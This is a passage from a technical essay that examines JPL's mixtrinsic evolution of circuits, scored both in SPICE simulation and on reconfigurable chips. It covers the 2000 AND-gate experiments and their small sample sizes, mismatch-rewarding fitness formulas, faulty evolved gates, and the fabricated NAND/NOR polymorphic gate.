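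The survey also gives an idea of how often a search needs the true test. One set of experiments converged correctly and consistently when more than half of all evaluations used the true test. Another converged correctly in most cases with 30%, by grouping similar candidates and testing representatives of each group. These percentages are only a rough guide for mixtrinsic evolution, where a circuit has to satisfy both evaluators and neither merely stands in for the other.

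### The claimed benefits

Stoica and colleagues at JPL thought the method's greatest advantage was that engineers could use software to analyse the resulting circuit outside the conditions in which it evolved, which could save a great deal of testing. Other researchers had proposed scoring every candidate over a whole range of operating conditions, but the JPL group considered this too demanding for anything but simple cases. With mixtrinsic evolution, an engineer could evolve a circuit at one temperature and supply voltage, then simulate it at others.

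The selection argument supports part of this claim. If a circuit scores well in both places, the simulator reproduces its behaviour under the test conditions, which gives the engineer a sensible starting point. The simulator may still be wrong under other conditions. For example, JPL's evolved rectifier failed above 10 kilohertz. A simulation that left out the chip's stray capacitances might agree with the chip at the test frequency but wrongly predict that the circuit would still work at 20 kilohertz. Checking such predictions requires measuring the circuit under the new conditions. The two evaluators can also miss the same fault.

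Stoica and colleagues go further and call this the only way to gain insight into an evolved hardware solution and confidence in it. But a simpler alternative is to evolve circuits on the chip alone, simulate the finished ones and keep those that work. Roughly 30% to 50% of the gates Trefzer evolved at Heidelberg would have passed this filter. Filtering takes one simulation per finished circuit, whereas combined scoring with 30 candidates and 30 generations takes 900 per run. Mixing is more useful when very few chip-evolved circuits pass, as with JPL's bell curves, because selection can steer the search towards portable circuits instead of leaving them to chance.

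The group also expected mixtrinsic circuits to be more portable to other chips. This is plausible for circuits that would otherwise rely on a peculiarity of one chip, since the simulator doesn't include it. But a circuit can score well in both evaluations and still be very sensitive to manufacturing differences. If it needs a transistor property to lie within 1% of its nominal value, and both the model and the test chip happen to meet that requirement, neither score will reveal the problem. Thompson's use of several chips addresses this more directly. However, as Stoica and colleagues point out, it cannot guarantee that a circuit will work on yet another chip, and it doesn't make the circuit easier to analyse in software.

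Testing the claim would require a comparison with circuits evolved only on the chip. Stoica and colleagues found in 1999 that such circuits already worked on other chips from the same fabrication lot, so the comparison would need chips from different lots or manufacturing processes to show any improvement.

The 2000 paper also predicts that the evolved designs will be more likely to follow common design rules and, if they are new, more likely to be patentable, because they would be general and not depend on one fabrication process. Selection should work against some rule-breaking circuits, such as those whose floating gates settle at different voltages in the simulator and on the chip. But other unusual circuits can score well in both places, and neither score depends on whether a human designer would approve of the wiring. The patent claim depends on the circuits working across fabrication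 processes, which needs evidence, and the paper gives no example of a patented mixtrinsic circuit.

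## The AND-gate experiments of 2000

To test their method, Stoica and colleagues evolved an AND gate, whose output is high only when both inputs are high. They evolved it with four kinds of scoring: simulator alone, chip alone, combined and complementary. No other known experiment compares all four on the same task. In the abstract, they write that the experiments demonstrate "the efficiency of mixtrinsic EHW in solving this problem", where EHW is evolvable hardware and the problem is portability.

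### The four kinds of run

Every run used one cell of the transistor array and a population of 30 candidates for 30 generations, so it could test at most 900 of the 16.8 million possible switch settings. Each high input lasted 5 milliseconds, during which the test bench took 20 samples of the chip's output. The simulated responses in the paper last 20 milliseconds, long enough for each of the four input combinations (00, 01, 10 and 11) to appear once. The fitness function rewarded higher output voltages at logical 1.

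| Scoring | Runs | Tests per run | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator only | about 20 | 900 simulations | Of two circuits, the top scorer failed on the chip and the other worked |
| Chip only | about 20 | 900 chip tests | One example circuit failed in simulation |
| Combined | 5 | 900 of each | Best six circuits behaved alike in both |
| Complementary, P = 0.5 | 5 | about 450 of each | Best six circuits behaved alike in both |

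The paper discusses the two best circuits from the last generation of a simulator-only run. The one with the higher fitness did not work when the group loaded it into the chip, but the runner-up did. The fitness function may have contributed to the failure. If an error in the model raised a circuit's simulated output at logical 1, the circuit would have scored higher for a voltage that the chip could not produce. Stoica and colleagues did not trace the failure to particular switches or transistors, so this explanation is a guess.

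The chip-only example is the best circuit at the end of one run. It worked as an AND gate on the chip but gave an invalid response in SPICE.

The example circuit from the combined runs gave a valid response both in SPICE and on the chip. The complementary runs produced a slightly different circuit, whose response the group calls identical to the first circuit's.

The group then tested the best six circuits of the last generation both in the simulator and on the chip. They write that the responses were similar "in all experiments". Since the other runs had produced the failures, they presumably mean the ten mixed runs, which would make 60 circuits.

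This agreement is expected with combined scoring, because a high average requires both responses to be close to the target. The search's success is more informative, because it indicates that the cell contains AND gates that work both in SPICE and on the chip, and that a search of 900 candidates is enough to find them.

With complementary scoring, apparently none of the five runs had a circuit among its final best six that worked only in the simulator. This result was less predictable, since such a circuit could easily have made the top six if its last test happened to be in the simulator. It might also have outscored the portable circuits, because the fitness function rewarded a higher voltage at logical 1. The absence of such circuits is mild evidence that, at least for this gate, exploits persist less than they would in the worst case under tournament selection.

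### How much ten runs can show

The paper gives no success rate for the simulator-only and chip-only runs. It says that "some" circuits evolved in simulation fail on the chip and that "many" evolved on the chip fail in simulation, but that passage refers to the 1999 experiments. For the AND gate, it reports the outcome of only three circuits from about 40 runs.

This matters because a single failure among 20 runs is compatible with a very low failure rate. Suppose that mixing had no effect and that every run, of whatever kind, had a 5% chance of producing a circuit that was not portable. The chance of at least one failure in 20 runs would then be 64%, and the chance of none in ten runs would be 60%. The chance of at least one failure in the simulator-only runs, at least one in the chip-only runs and none in the mixed runs would be 0.64 × 0.64 × 0.60, or about 25%. The reported pattern could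 therefore easily be due to chance.

Luck is a poor explanation if failures are common. At a failure rate of 50%, the chance of ten successes in a row is 1 in 1,024. Trefzer's failure rates of about 50% to 70% at Heidelberg make a rate that high plausible, but those gates came from a different chip, genetic algorithm and simulation model, so these rates can't replace the missing JPL figures.

A count of the successful chip-only runs would have shown whether the mixed runs did significantly better. Fisher's exact test is a standard way to compare small numbers of successes and failures. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, ten successes in ten mixed runs would be significantly better only if no more than 13 of the 20 chip-only runs had succeeded. For the five combined runs on their own, the limit would be nine of 20.

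The success rate of the mixed runs is also uncertain. If the true rate is p, the probability of ten successes in ten runs is p¹⁰, which is below 5% when p is less than about 0.74. The ten successes therefore rule out a true rate below about 74%, with 95% confidence. This calculation pools two scoring methods, which may not work equally well. Each method succeeded in all five of its runs, which is still compatible with a true rate as low as 55%.

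The lower limit is based on the ten runs, not all 60 circuits, because the six best circuits of a run share ancestors. After 30 generations in a population of only 30, they may differ by one or two switches, or not at all, so if one is portable, the others probably are too. Counting all 60 would wrongly raise the lower limit to 95%.

The group could have done more runs. Testing 900 candidates on the chip at 20 milliseconds each takes 18 seconds of test signal. At the speeds Keymeulen and colleagues measured for bell-curve circuits, a combined run would take a little over three minutes, and fifteen more would take less than an hour. An AND gate requires a transient simulation, which is slower, but the group had a supercomputer.

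The choice of task also limits the result. A logic gate's output only has to be clearly high or clearly low, so the gate can tolerate considerable disagreement between model and chip. A circuit that produces a bell curve has to be right at every point, but the 2000 paper reports no mixed runs for that task, even though JPL's bell-curve circuits had failed a year earlier when moved between simulator and chip in either direction.

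Stoica and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They say in a footnote that their view of simulated evolution is "strongly biased" by experience with one model and one kind of hardware. They are mainly concerned with analog circuits, especially those that don't use well-understood building blocks such as operational amplifiers, and they add that reducing the errors in models and tests would justify more confidence in simulated solutions. They also call the agreement between SPICE and the chip "only empirical evidence", though they think there is good reason to expect selection to favour it. These caveats are more careful than the abstract, but they don't cover the number of runs or the absence of a success rate for the other two methods.

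### Agreement and transfer

A more basic problem than the sample size is that the group judged the final circuits with the same simulator and the same type of chip used to select them. The experiment therefore shows that selecting circuits for similar behavior in the simulator and on the chip produces such circuits, but not that they would work on a device that wasn't used in the selection. The paper predicts that mixtrinsic circuits will be more portable to other hardware, but it reports no test of this. In the 1999 study, by contrast, Stoica and colleagues moved circuits evolved on one chip to others from the same lot, where they continued to work.

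Engineers who test automated driving systems face a similar problem, because a car may behave differently in a simulator than on the road. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies of this gap. For each study, they recorded separately the real-world information used in the method and the evidence used to evaluate it. They warn that including real-world content does not by itself establish that simulated and physical tests lead to the same verdict. In JPL's experiment, the chip measurements were both part of the method and evidence for evaluating it.

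*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) describes MultiSim, a program that evolves road layouts on which a lane-keeping system drives out of its lane. MultiSim runs each road in two simulators and favours those on which the system fails by a similar margin in both. This resembles combined scoring, except that MultiSim treats the two scores as separate objectives and also minimises the gap between them. To validate the failures, the researchers ran a sample of them five times each in a third simulator, which the search had not used, and counted a failure as valid only if it happened all five times.

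Every road in the sample had already caused a failure in both of the first two simulators. The share that also caused a failure in the third ranged from about 25% to 99%. Both extremes came from the same pair of simulators, with an average of 99% over ten runs for one lane-keeping system and about 25% over six runs for another. Perfect agreement between two simulators was therefore a poor guide to the result in a third.

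Joint scoring still seems to have helped. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 47% for searches that used one simulator, but the comparison favours MultiSim. A failure found with one simulator had to recur in two others to count as valid, while MultiSim's failures had already occurred in two simulators and had to recur in only one more. A fairer comparison would discard the single-simulator failures that don't recur in a second simulator, then compare the rest with MultiSim's in the third. For one of the three lane-keeping systems, a search in a single simulator found about as many valid failures as the best pair of simulators did. The final check was also a simulation, so the study doesn't show how a real car would behave.

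The equivalent check for mixtrinsic circuits would be to measure the winners of all four kinds of run on a chip that had scored none of them. Chips of the same model can differ noticeably. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) loaded the same hand-made oscillator into four programmable logic chips of one model at room temperature. Its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 megahertz, a spread of nearly 6%. A simulator with one set of component values would predict the same frequency for all four chips.

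A spread of 6% would ruin a circuit that has to oscillate within 1% of a target frequency, but it would hardly matter to an AND gate whose inputs last 5 milliseconds. The AND gate is therefore a poor test of portability between chips, because gates evolved on a single chip would probably transfer too, as Trefzer's did. A more demanding circuit would be more likely to reveal an advantage of mixtrinsic evolution.

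Testing on a third chip would still miss some faults if it used the same test signal. In their 2004 paper, Stoica and colleagues warn that a circuit may respond correctly to the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 in that order, yet respond too slowly when 11 comes directly after 00. A two-input gate has twelve possible changes of input, six of which should change the output of an AND gate. This sequence contains three changes, and only the one from 10 to 11 should change the output, so the output never has to fall during the test.

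In the 2004 paper, an OR gate evolved with only those four inputs produced the correct outputs, but its output fell very slowly when the group tested the missing changes. A test needs seven inputs instead of four to include all six output changes, so it takes nearly twice as long. The 20-millisecond responses in the 2000 paper have room for only four inputs. If one of the mixed-run AND gates had the same fault, the tests in SPICE and on the chip could both have missed it, and the two responses would still have matched.

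Another shared blind spot is the load, meaning whatever the gate has to drive. The 2004 paper describes an AND gate from an earlier experiment. Its inputs went to the source and drain terminals of transistors, which, unlike gate terminals, can draw a steady current from the circuit that feeds them. The AND gate worked with a fixed capacitor at its output, but its output voltage degraded when it drove a copy of itself. This is a serious fault because logic gates normally drive other logic gates. Testing the gate on its own would not reveal the fault, however closely the simulator and the chip agreed.

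Temperature can also expose faults. Tech Briefs describes an AND gate evolved for 27°C whose response included a spurious signal that grew as the temperature rose to 180°C. The researchers had to evolve another gate for the higher temperature. Stoica and colleagues hoped engineers could use SPICE to predict such problems in mixtrinsic circuits, but they do not report heating any gates from the mixed runs or comparing them with a simulation at the same temperature.

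### Rewarding mismatches

The 2000 paper also describes runs with the opposite aim, which reward circuits that work on the chip and fail in the simulator. Stoica and colleagues were still carrying out these mismatching experiments when they wrote it. Each candidate went through both tests, and the program used one of two formulas for fitness:

F = f_chip / f_sim, or F = f_chip + 1 / f_sim.

In preliminary experiments, the resulting circuits responded as expected on the chip but poorly in simulation. The paper does not give the number of runs or show any of the circuits. If the result holds, it supports the argument behind the matching runs, because reversing the reward reversed the outcome. Selection could then push the population either towards agreement between chip and simulation or away from it.

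However, both formulas can favour a circuit that works badly on the chip if it works even worse in the simulator. The scores below are invented, and a perfect score is 1.0. The last column shows a simple alternative, the difference between the two scores.

| Candidate | Chip | Simulator | Ratio | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good on the chip | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 0.60 |
| Poor on the chip, worse in simulation | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8.0 | 20.4 | 0.35 |
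| Useless in both | 0.0 | 0.05 | 0.0 | 20.0 | −0.05 |

The ratio ranks the second circuit above the first, although the first is a much better example of what the group wanted. The sum is worse, because it ranks even a circuit that does nothing useful on the chip far above the first. This happens because f_chip can add at most 1 to the total, while 1 / f_sim grows without limit as the simulated score approaches zero. The difference puts the three circuits in a sensible order. Another option is to require a minimum score on the chip, say 0.8, and then look for the lowest simulated score among the circuits that reach it.

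The formulas also depend on how fitness is scored. In one version from Stoica's tutorial, fitness is the negative of the weighted error. With that score, a circuit with an error of 1 on the chip and 10 in simulation would have a ratio of 0.1, while one with the errors reversed would have a ratio of 10. The search would then reward circuits that work in the simulator and fail on the chip. The ratio makes sense only for positive scores that rise with quality, and the 2000 paper doesn't specify the scale.

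An engineer could use mismatching runs to find errors in a model. Ordinary evolution reveals such errors only when it happens to exploit them, while a mismatching run searches for them directly. The engineer could collect the circuits with the largest disagreements, look for shared switches or connections, and measure those parts of the chip. Repeating the search after correcting the model would show whether the disagreements had disappeared. Swapping f_chip and f_sim would produce circuits that look good in simulation but fail on the chip, exposing the errors that are more dangerous for anyone who designs circuits in software.

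A mismatching search would also favour circuits that SPICE fails to solve and circuits that benefit from leftover charge on the chip. These disagreements would have nothing to do with the model, so the engineer would need to repeat the simulation with different starting values and measure the circuit again on its own before drawing any conclusion about the model.

Sorokin and colleagues tried a similar search with driving simulators. They changed MultiSim to maximise the gap between the two simulators' scores and ran it five times for each lane-keeping system. When they examined disagreements by hand, they found that in the BeamNG simulator one system sometimes moved into the left lane on a short stretch of road before a left turn, but it stayed in its lane in the Donkey simulator. They suspected differences in how the simulated vehicles steer and how the simulators draw the road, but did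 not investigate further because doing so would probably have required debugging the simulators.

To improve the ordinary search, they also trained a classifier on roads where the two simulators had agreed or disagreed, and had MultiSim skip any new road with a predicted probability of disagreement above 70%. For the system with the worst results, the average number of valid failures per run rose from 4.1 to 8.3, though the results varied widely between the six runs. For the other two systems, the averages rose only from 23.0 to 25.3 and from 15.5 to 15.8. Before each SPICE simulation, a similar classifier for the transistor array could take the 24 switch settings as input and reject circuits that were unlikely to be portable.

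Sorokin and colleagues mapped the predicted disagreements for one system and found most of them near the boundary between the roads on which it passed and those on which it failed. In such borderline cases, a small difference between two simulators is enough to change the verdict. Similarly, if an AND gate's output is close to the voltage that separates 0 from 1, a slight error in the model could turn a pass into a failure. Comparing the simulated and measured output voltages directly would be a better way to find serious errors in a model than comparing pass or fail verdicts.

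The other possible use is to exploit physical effects that the model leaves out. Whitley and colleagues give the example of a circuit that Thompson evolved to tell two tones apart. It used 100 of the chip's 24,000 logic gates and relied on physical properties of the silicon for a task that had seemed impossible with so few resources. Thompson found it by evolving circuits on the chip alone, without rewarding them for failing in a simulator. Such a reward would steer the search towards unusual physics, but it would also reject good circuits merely because SPICE could simulate them.

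## Mixing simulation models, and the gate that was fabricated

In its original form, mixtrinsic evolution needs a reconfigurable chip, which limits the circuits it can find. JPL's transistor array, for instance, allows only the connections its switches can make. In *Polymorphic Electronics*, Stoica, Zebulum and Keymeulen also evolved circuits in which any transistor could connect to any other and the program chose each transistor's width and length. No reconfigurable chip could hold such circuits, so the group could score them only in simulation.

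Free wiring also suits circuits intended for manufacture, because it uses no switches. A circuit evolved on the array may depend on the array's imperfect switches, so an engineer making it as an ordinary chip with fixed wiring may have to copy them too. But freely wired circuits can't be measured on the array, so software has to guard against ones that work only in the simulator.

### Mixtures of simulation models

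A second simulation model can replace the chip. Stoica and colleagues credit this extension to a 2003 conference paper by Guo, Stoica, Zebulum and Keymeulen, *Development of Consistent Equivalent Models by Mixed-Mode Search*. The models can differ in their level of detail or in the fabrication process they represent. JPL's 2004 paper describes the idea but gives no results from the 2003 work. It calls such mixtures mixtrinsic, although they involve no physical measurement.

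Mixing models of different fabrication processes works much like the original method. Transistors from different processes begin to conduct at different gate voltages, for example, so a circuit that depends on one exact value will score badly under one of the models. Neither model is more correct, and the circuit has to satisfy both. The group wanted designs as general as the textbook NAND gate, which works in many processes. They accepted that a circuit built for high performance in one process might not work in another.

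Mixing levels of detail is instead meant to save time. For Hewlett-Packard's 0.5-micron process, JPL had a detailed transistor model from the manufacturer, called BSIM, and a simpler, faster one called level 3. Stoica and colleagues suggest scoring most of the population with level 3 and the rest with BSIM. If BSIM took five times as long per candidate, using it for 10% of the candidates would make a run only 1.4 times as long as using level 3 alone.

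Complementary scoring has the same weakness here. A circuit could beat every rival under the fast model and lose to every rival under the full one. With two-candidate tournaments and 90% of tests on the fast model, the number of copies of that circuit would grow by an average factor of 1.8 per generation while it was rare. Using the full model for the other 10% of tests would therefore not remove it, and the finished circuits would still need checking with the full model.

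The full model is also the better of the two, so an engineer has no reason to reject a circuit that works in BSIM but fails in level 3, yet a mixture would penalise it. JPL's alternative was to score every candidate with the fast model, then simulate all the successful circuits again with BSIM, including its versions for unusually fast and slow transistors. This is not a mixture, because the full model doesn't influence selection. Stoica and colleagues compared the fast model with measurements on silicon and found it accurate enough for logic gates, but they expected it to fail for designs at the limits of performance, such as those running at very high frequencies.

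They propose the same choice for temperature and supply voltage. A program can test every candidate under all conditions, test a few that way, or test only the winner at the end. Two versions of the transistor model, two supply voltages and two temperatures give eight combinations of extremes. A run with 40 candidates and 400 generations makes up to 16,000 evaluations, so testing every candidate under all eight combinations would take up to 128,000 simulations. Testing only the winner adds eight simulations to the 16,000.

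In JPL's experience, most circuits evolved under partial testing also worked when the supply voltage changed by 10% in either direction and at temperatures from −20 to 200°C. The paper does not say how many failed. Stoica and colleagues add that leaving the full test until the end may not always be the fastest approach, since the whole run is wasted if the winning circuit fails.

None of these mixtures can detect an effect that every model leaves out. For example, two transistor models that both omitted the capacitances of the chip's layout, as one simulation of the Heidelberg ring did, could agree perfectly on the wrong speed. Software-only mixing loses the advantage of a real chip, which includes those capacitances whether or not anyone has thought of them.

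### Three faulty gates

Three gates that JPL evolved earlier had a different problem. Each passed its fitness test but failed when the group tried it under conditions that the test had left out. The 2004 paper uses them to argue that tests for an evolved circuit must cover more than tests for a conventional one. A human designer starts from familiar building blocks that usually have the other desired properties too. Evolution doesn't start from such blocks, and the group wrote in 2001 that "If we don't ask for it, evolution will not volunteer a solution".

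The OR gate is the one whose output fell very slowly. Its four test inputs never required the output to fall, so the test could not detect this. An output rises or falls by charging or discharging the capacitance connected to it, often through different transistors, so one can be fast while the other is slow. Suppose the capacitance is 1 picofarad, and the gate charges it through 10 kilohms but discharges it through 10 megohms. The output would rise in roughly 10 nanoseconds and take about 10 microseconds to fall, but the slow fall would not lower the gate's score in this test.

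The longer test that exposed the fault applied seven inputs for about a microsecond each: 00, 10, 00, 01, 00, 11 and 00. Even this test omits input changes that should leave the output high, such as 01 to 10, when a gate might briefly drop to 0.

The AND gate lost output voltage when it drove a copy of itself, because its inputs drew current from the circuit that fed them. Such losses can compound: if each gate passed on 80% of the voltage it received, a chain of four would output only 41% of the original voltage.

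Stoica and colleagues suggest two remedies. The program can connect each candidate circuit's output to a copy of the same circuit, which tests both how well the circuit drives others and how much current it draws from them, but makes the simulation larger and slower. Alternatively, the program can allow inputs to connect only to transistor gates, which draw almost no steady current. In JPL's experiments, this restriction cut the time needed to evolve logic gates that could drive one another by almost a factor of ten, because it used an engineer's knowledge to exclude a class of faulty circuits that the fitness test would otherwise have to find.

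The NAND gate was correct in a test lasting 10 microseconds and wrong in one lasting 100 seconds. JPL evolved several circuits of this kind, which work only if the inputs change before stored charge has leaked away. A voltage V₀ held on a capacitance C that leaks through a resistance R decays as

V(t) = V₀ e^(−t/RC).

For example, with 10 femtofarads and 10 gigohms, RC is 100 microseconds. During a 10-microsecond test, the voltage would fall by less than 10%, and a transistor controlled by it would behave almost as if it were connected to a supply. After a second, the voltage would be practically zero.

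Testing only with slow signals causes the opposite problem, since it tends to produce slow gates. The fitness test therefore has to cover both timescales. Stoica and colleagues describe this as another form of mixtrinsic evolution, one that mixes two kinds of analysis of one model instead of two models. This form is closer to the original idea than mixing fast and full transistor models, because a gate that fails at either timescale is useless and neither test can replace the other.

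Analysing every candidate twice takes more time, and the group's faster solution was one long transient analysis with small time steps. It runs long enough for stored charge to leak away, and the small steps show how quickly the output responds to each change. In the 2005 tutorial, Stoica also suggests a larger load on the output, which a gate can charge quickly only if it can supply plenty of current.

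### Faults that a chip would also miss

Measuring these gates on a chip during evolution would probably not have helped if the chip had received the same tests. A transistor that discharges its output slowly in SPICE will usually do so on silicon too, and if the test never requires the output to fall, both scores can be perfect. The fitness is then perfect under combined scoring with any weight, under the lower of the two scores, and under complementary scoring with either evaluator. Mixtrinsic evolution penalises circuits for which the simulator and the chip disagree, so it cannot detect a flaw in the test that leaves them in agreement.

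A test bench could still expose such a fault by accident. If the bench repeated the four OR-gate inputs without a pause, the output would have to fall when the inputs changed from 11 back to 00. A simulation that runs through the sequence once, starting from settled voltages, would not include that change. The NAND gate might also fail if its stored charge leaked faster on the chip than in the model. But a designer can't rely on these accidents, and adding the missing inputs is easier.

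Experiments that scored circuits on real chips support this argument. In the Heidelberg study of test order, most of the NOR gates evolved with a rising sweep were useless under any other sequence, even though every candidate had run on a real chip. Langeheine and colleagues then tested all their gates more thoroughly, with rising, falling and random sequences, both assignments of the inputs, and a second chip. They counted a gate as successful only if its error stayed below 140 millivolts in all 13 measurements, including the one from the evolutionary run. Some gates evolved with the simple sweep met this standard, including the best NAND gate from 90 runs. Evolution can therefore find a good circuit even with a poor test, but the test doesn't select for one.

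*REPOMO32*, a later paper by Sekanina, Ruzicka and colleagues at Brno University of Technology, describes a chip with 32 configurable logic elements, on which they evolved a circuit with three inputs and two functions. At one supply voltage the circuit reports whether the number of 1s is odd, and at another whether most inputs are 1. The program scored every candidate on the chip and took an average of 875 generations to find a working circuit over ten runs. The paper shows two logically correct circuits, but measurements of their output signals showed that one produced many more glitches, or brief false pulses, than the other. Although the fitness score came from the same physical chip, it could not have revealed this difference.

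JPL's own work on a faster chip-based system led to a similar conclusion. In *Evolving circuits in seconds*, Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues (2002) distinguish problems caused by rapid reuse of the hardware, such as leftover charge, from those caused by a fitness function that omits something the user wants. They give the timescale of logic circuits as an example of the second. A simulator can help with the first problem because it can start every candidate from the same state. The second requires a better fitness function or further tests, whether the scores come from a simulator or a chip.

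A simulator has an advantage for slow tests. The 2002 system evaluated about 100,000 circuits in tens to hundreds of seconds. If every candidate needed a 100-second test, the same number would take 116 days, because a chip cannot speed up the test. SPICE can take large time steps while little is changing, or use a DC analysis to calculate the settled voltages directly. That makes it practical to look for faults such as the NAND gate's during evolution, if somebody has thought to include the test.

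### The NAND/NOR gate

JPL applied some of these lessons to circuits that it then had manufactured. In *Silicon validation of evolution-designed circuits*, Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues (2003) reported evolving several circuits in simulation and fabricating them in a 0.5-micron CMOS process. They called this the first silicon implementation of circuits evolved in simulation. Evolved circuits had run on reconfigurable chips before, but JPL's chips had permanent wiring.

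The best-known of them, and the example in the 2004 paper, is a logic gate that acts as NAND at a supply voltage of 3.3 volts and as NOR at 1.8 volts. JPL calls such circuits polymorphic, because a change in their surroundings changes their function. An earlier one, which existed only in simulation, acted as AND at 27°C and as OR at 125°C. NAND and NOR both give 1 for the inputs 00 and 0 for 11. They differ only for 01 and 10, where NAND gives 1 and NOR gives 0, so the supply voltage has to change the output in just those two cases.

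The 2004 paper's circuit diagram shows the gate with six transistors. (The caption in NASA's short 2005 Tech Briefs account lists ten, which may refer to another version.) Standard NAND and NOR gates have four transistors each, and a conventional circuit that does both would need more to select between them. Possible uses include programmable logic cells and spare gates for correcting design errors. Changing the supply voltage could also switch thousands of gates within nanoseconds, without loading new settings into each one. In an award entry for the gate, Stoica and colleagues wrote that designing it with six transistors or fewer would be a complex task for a human.

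The program chose the wiring and the transistor sizes. Each gene described one transistor by its type, width, length and three connections. Circuits typically began with three or four transistors and could grow to 30, although Stoica's tutorial gives a limit of eight for the fabricated circuits. Whenever the program found an unconnected point, it added another component there, which removed one source of the floating gates that had caused trouble on the transistor array. Most runs used 40 candidates and 400 generations.

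The group evolved this gate entirely in simulation and scored every candidate with the simplified transistor model. They used three of the paper's techniques: testing every input change that should change the output, allowing inputs to connect only to transistor gates, and extending the transient analysis to 1.5 seconds. They used neither of the mixing techniques, the one for speed or the one for robustness. The long analysis is the only link to mixtrinsic evolution, and the paper introduces it as a way to avoid running separate tests at different timescales.

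After evolution, they simulated the gate driving a copy of itself. They also repeated the simulation with the full BSIM model and with another 0.5-micron technology, raised and lowered the supply voltage by 10%, and tried temperatures of −20 and 200°C. The gate passed all these checks. Tech Briefs makes clear that the robustness tests were simulations, so they do not show how the manufactured gate behaves at those temperatures. Stoica's tutorial says that another simulated gate, designed for 320°C, still needs validation on silicon because the model may be inaccurate. The model may also be inaccurate at 200°C, though that is closer to normal conditions.

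The program had evolved the gate for 1 kilohertz signals and a 40 picofarad load. The final circuit also worked at 1 megahertz with a 1 picofarad load, roughly the load of four similar gates. The lighter load explains only part of this thousandfold increase in frequency. If a gate's delay is proportional to its load, reducing the load from 40 picofarads to 1 makes the gate 40 times as fast, so it must already have been about 25 times faster than its original test required.

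The gate performed both functions on silicon. The 2004 paper shows the measured response to the four possible inputs, and Stoica and colleagues write that further tests using all the simulated input sequences agreed very well with the simulation. They do not quantify the error or say how many chips they measured. Tech Briefs says the gate works "substantially as intended".

Between 1.8 and 3.3 volts, the gate's function lies between NAND and NOR, and it tolerates less noise. According to the document that accompanies the Tech Brief, its peak current is ten times that of a conventional NOR gate, and better transistor sizes could reduce its power consumption. None of the three techniques used during evolution measures current, so a gate that wasted power could have passed all of them. Testing on a chip would have penalised the waste only if the test bench had measured the supply current and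 the program had included it in the fitness.

Another limitation, as Sekanina and colleagues point out, is that the voltage representing a 1 stays at 1.8 volts in both modes, even when the supply is at 3.3 volts. An ordinary gate on the same 3.3-volt supply might misread it, because the ordinary gate's PMOS transistors would still have 1.5 volts between gate and source, which is usually enough to keep them conducting when they should be off. JPL's test could not reveal this incompatibility because the gate was driving a copy of itself, which also used 1.8 volts for a 1. The Brno group designed its own NAND/NOR gate so that the voltage for a 1 rises with the supply, which lets the gate share a supply with ordinary gates.

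### Why simulation was enough for this gate

The fabricated gate is good evidence that an unusual circuit can evolve in simulation and work on silicon. Sekanina and colleagues call its structure very unconventional and say it breaks accepted rules for designing CMOS gates, so evolution did not just rediscover a familiar design. The gate also shows that a simplified model can be accurate enough for such a circuit. In 1999, the JPL group had concluded that only evolution in hardware guarantees a valid solution. Simulation still offers no guarantee before manufacture, but this gate evolved without any hardware and was a valid solution.

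The fabricated gate is not evidence that mixing scores makes circuits more portable, because the program did not mix them. It also can't be compared directly with the AND-gate runs of 2000, where circuits had to work on the reconfigurable array. The array's switches were among the parts that SPICE was most likely to simulate inaccurately, and the fabricated gate has none. Its inputs connect only to transistor gates, it has to produce only high and low voltages, and the program repaired unconnected points. Any of these differences might explain why it transferred so well.

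It's also unclear how much the three techniques contributed. There was good reason to use each one, since it addresses a fault that had appeared in an earlier gate. But the paper doesn't report fabricating a NAND/NOR gate evolved without them, so we can't tell which ones were necessary. One working design is also little evidence of the success rate. By the same calculation as for the ten mixed AND-gate runs, a single success rules out only a true rate below 5%, with 95% confidence. The group made several circuits, but the 2004 paper presents silicon results for only this one.

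It would have been useful to manufacture some of the rejected circuits as well. Gates with a handful of transistors take up very little space, so a prototype chip could have included the slow OR gate and the NAND gate that lost its charge alongside the successful design. If they had failed on silicon as SPICE predicted, that would have been evidence that simulation can identify bad evolved circuits as well as good ones. If the NAND gate had worked with slow signals, the leakage in the model would have been wrong, and the long simulation might have been rejecting usable circuits.

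## Use of the method by later circuit designers

JPL continued to use mixtrinsic evolution for polymorphic circuits. An April 2004 article in NASA Tech Briefs describes two ways of evolving them. One works entirely in simulation and lets the program connect transistors freely, as it did for the NAND/NOR gate. The other, mixtrinsic evolution, uses both simulated and real transistor arrays. The article defines it as testing circuits in random sequences of simulation and hardware, which corresponds to complementary scoring.

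A circuit evolved by the mixed method can run on the array as soon as the search ends, and the user can later load a different polymorphic gate into the same chip. But the array's switches restrict the wiring, and the circuits are sometimes more complicated than those evolved with ideal components because the search has to allow for the switches' real resistances. The article shows that JPL still used the method, but it gives no results for the mixed runs from which to judge how well the method worked.

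A second check would be especially useful for these circuits, because the model has to be right under two conditions instead of one. It also requires more testing, since combined scoring of a gate with two functions takes four tests per candidate. Changing a chip's supply voltage is quick, but heating a chip takes much longer than changing the temperature in a SPICE file.

### Dividing the specifications

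Outside JPL, the name "mixtrinsic evolution" appears mainly in a doctoral thesis from Kaiserslautern, Germany, *Bio-Inspired Circuit Sizing and Trimming Methods for Dynamically Reconfigurable Sensor Electronics* (Tawdross, 2007). Andreas König's group there was developing electronics for industrial sensors and wanted a single reconfigurable chip that could serve many kinds of sensor and readjust itself as it aged or warmed up. The thesis proposed a new form of mixtrinsic evolution for this purpose.

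In the thesis, Tawdross criticizes the original form of the method. According to Tawdross, the AND gate from JPL's mixed runs has four transistor gates connected to nothing, an input connected to a current source, and no connection to the power supply. Such a circuit can still work on the array because the array's "open" switches leak, and JPL's worked both in SPICE and on the chip. But a logic gate without a power supply must draw its output current from its inputs, so it might well lose voltage when driving a copy of itself, as another of JPL's AND gates did. The design also breaks several common design rules, although the 2000 paper predicted that mixtrinsic designs would be more likely to follow them.

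Tawdross blames the portability problem on unrestricted wiring and on fitness functions that leave out most of what industry requires of a circuit. The missing requirements explain how a useless circuit can pass its test, but not why the same circuit behaves differently in SPICE and on the chip.

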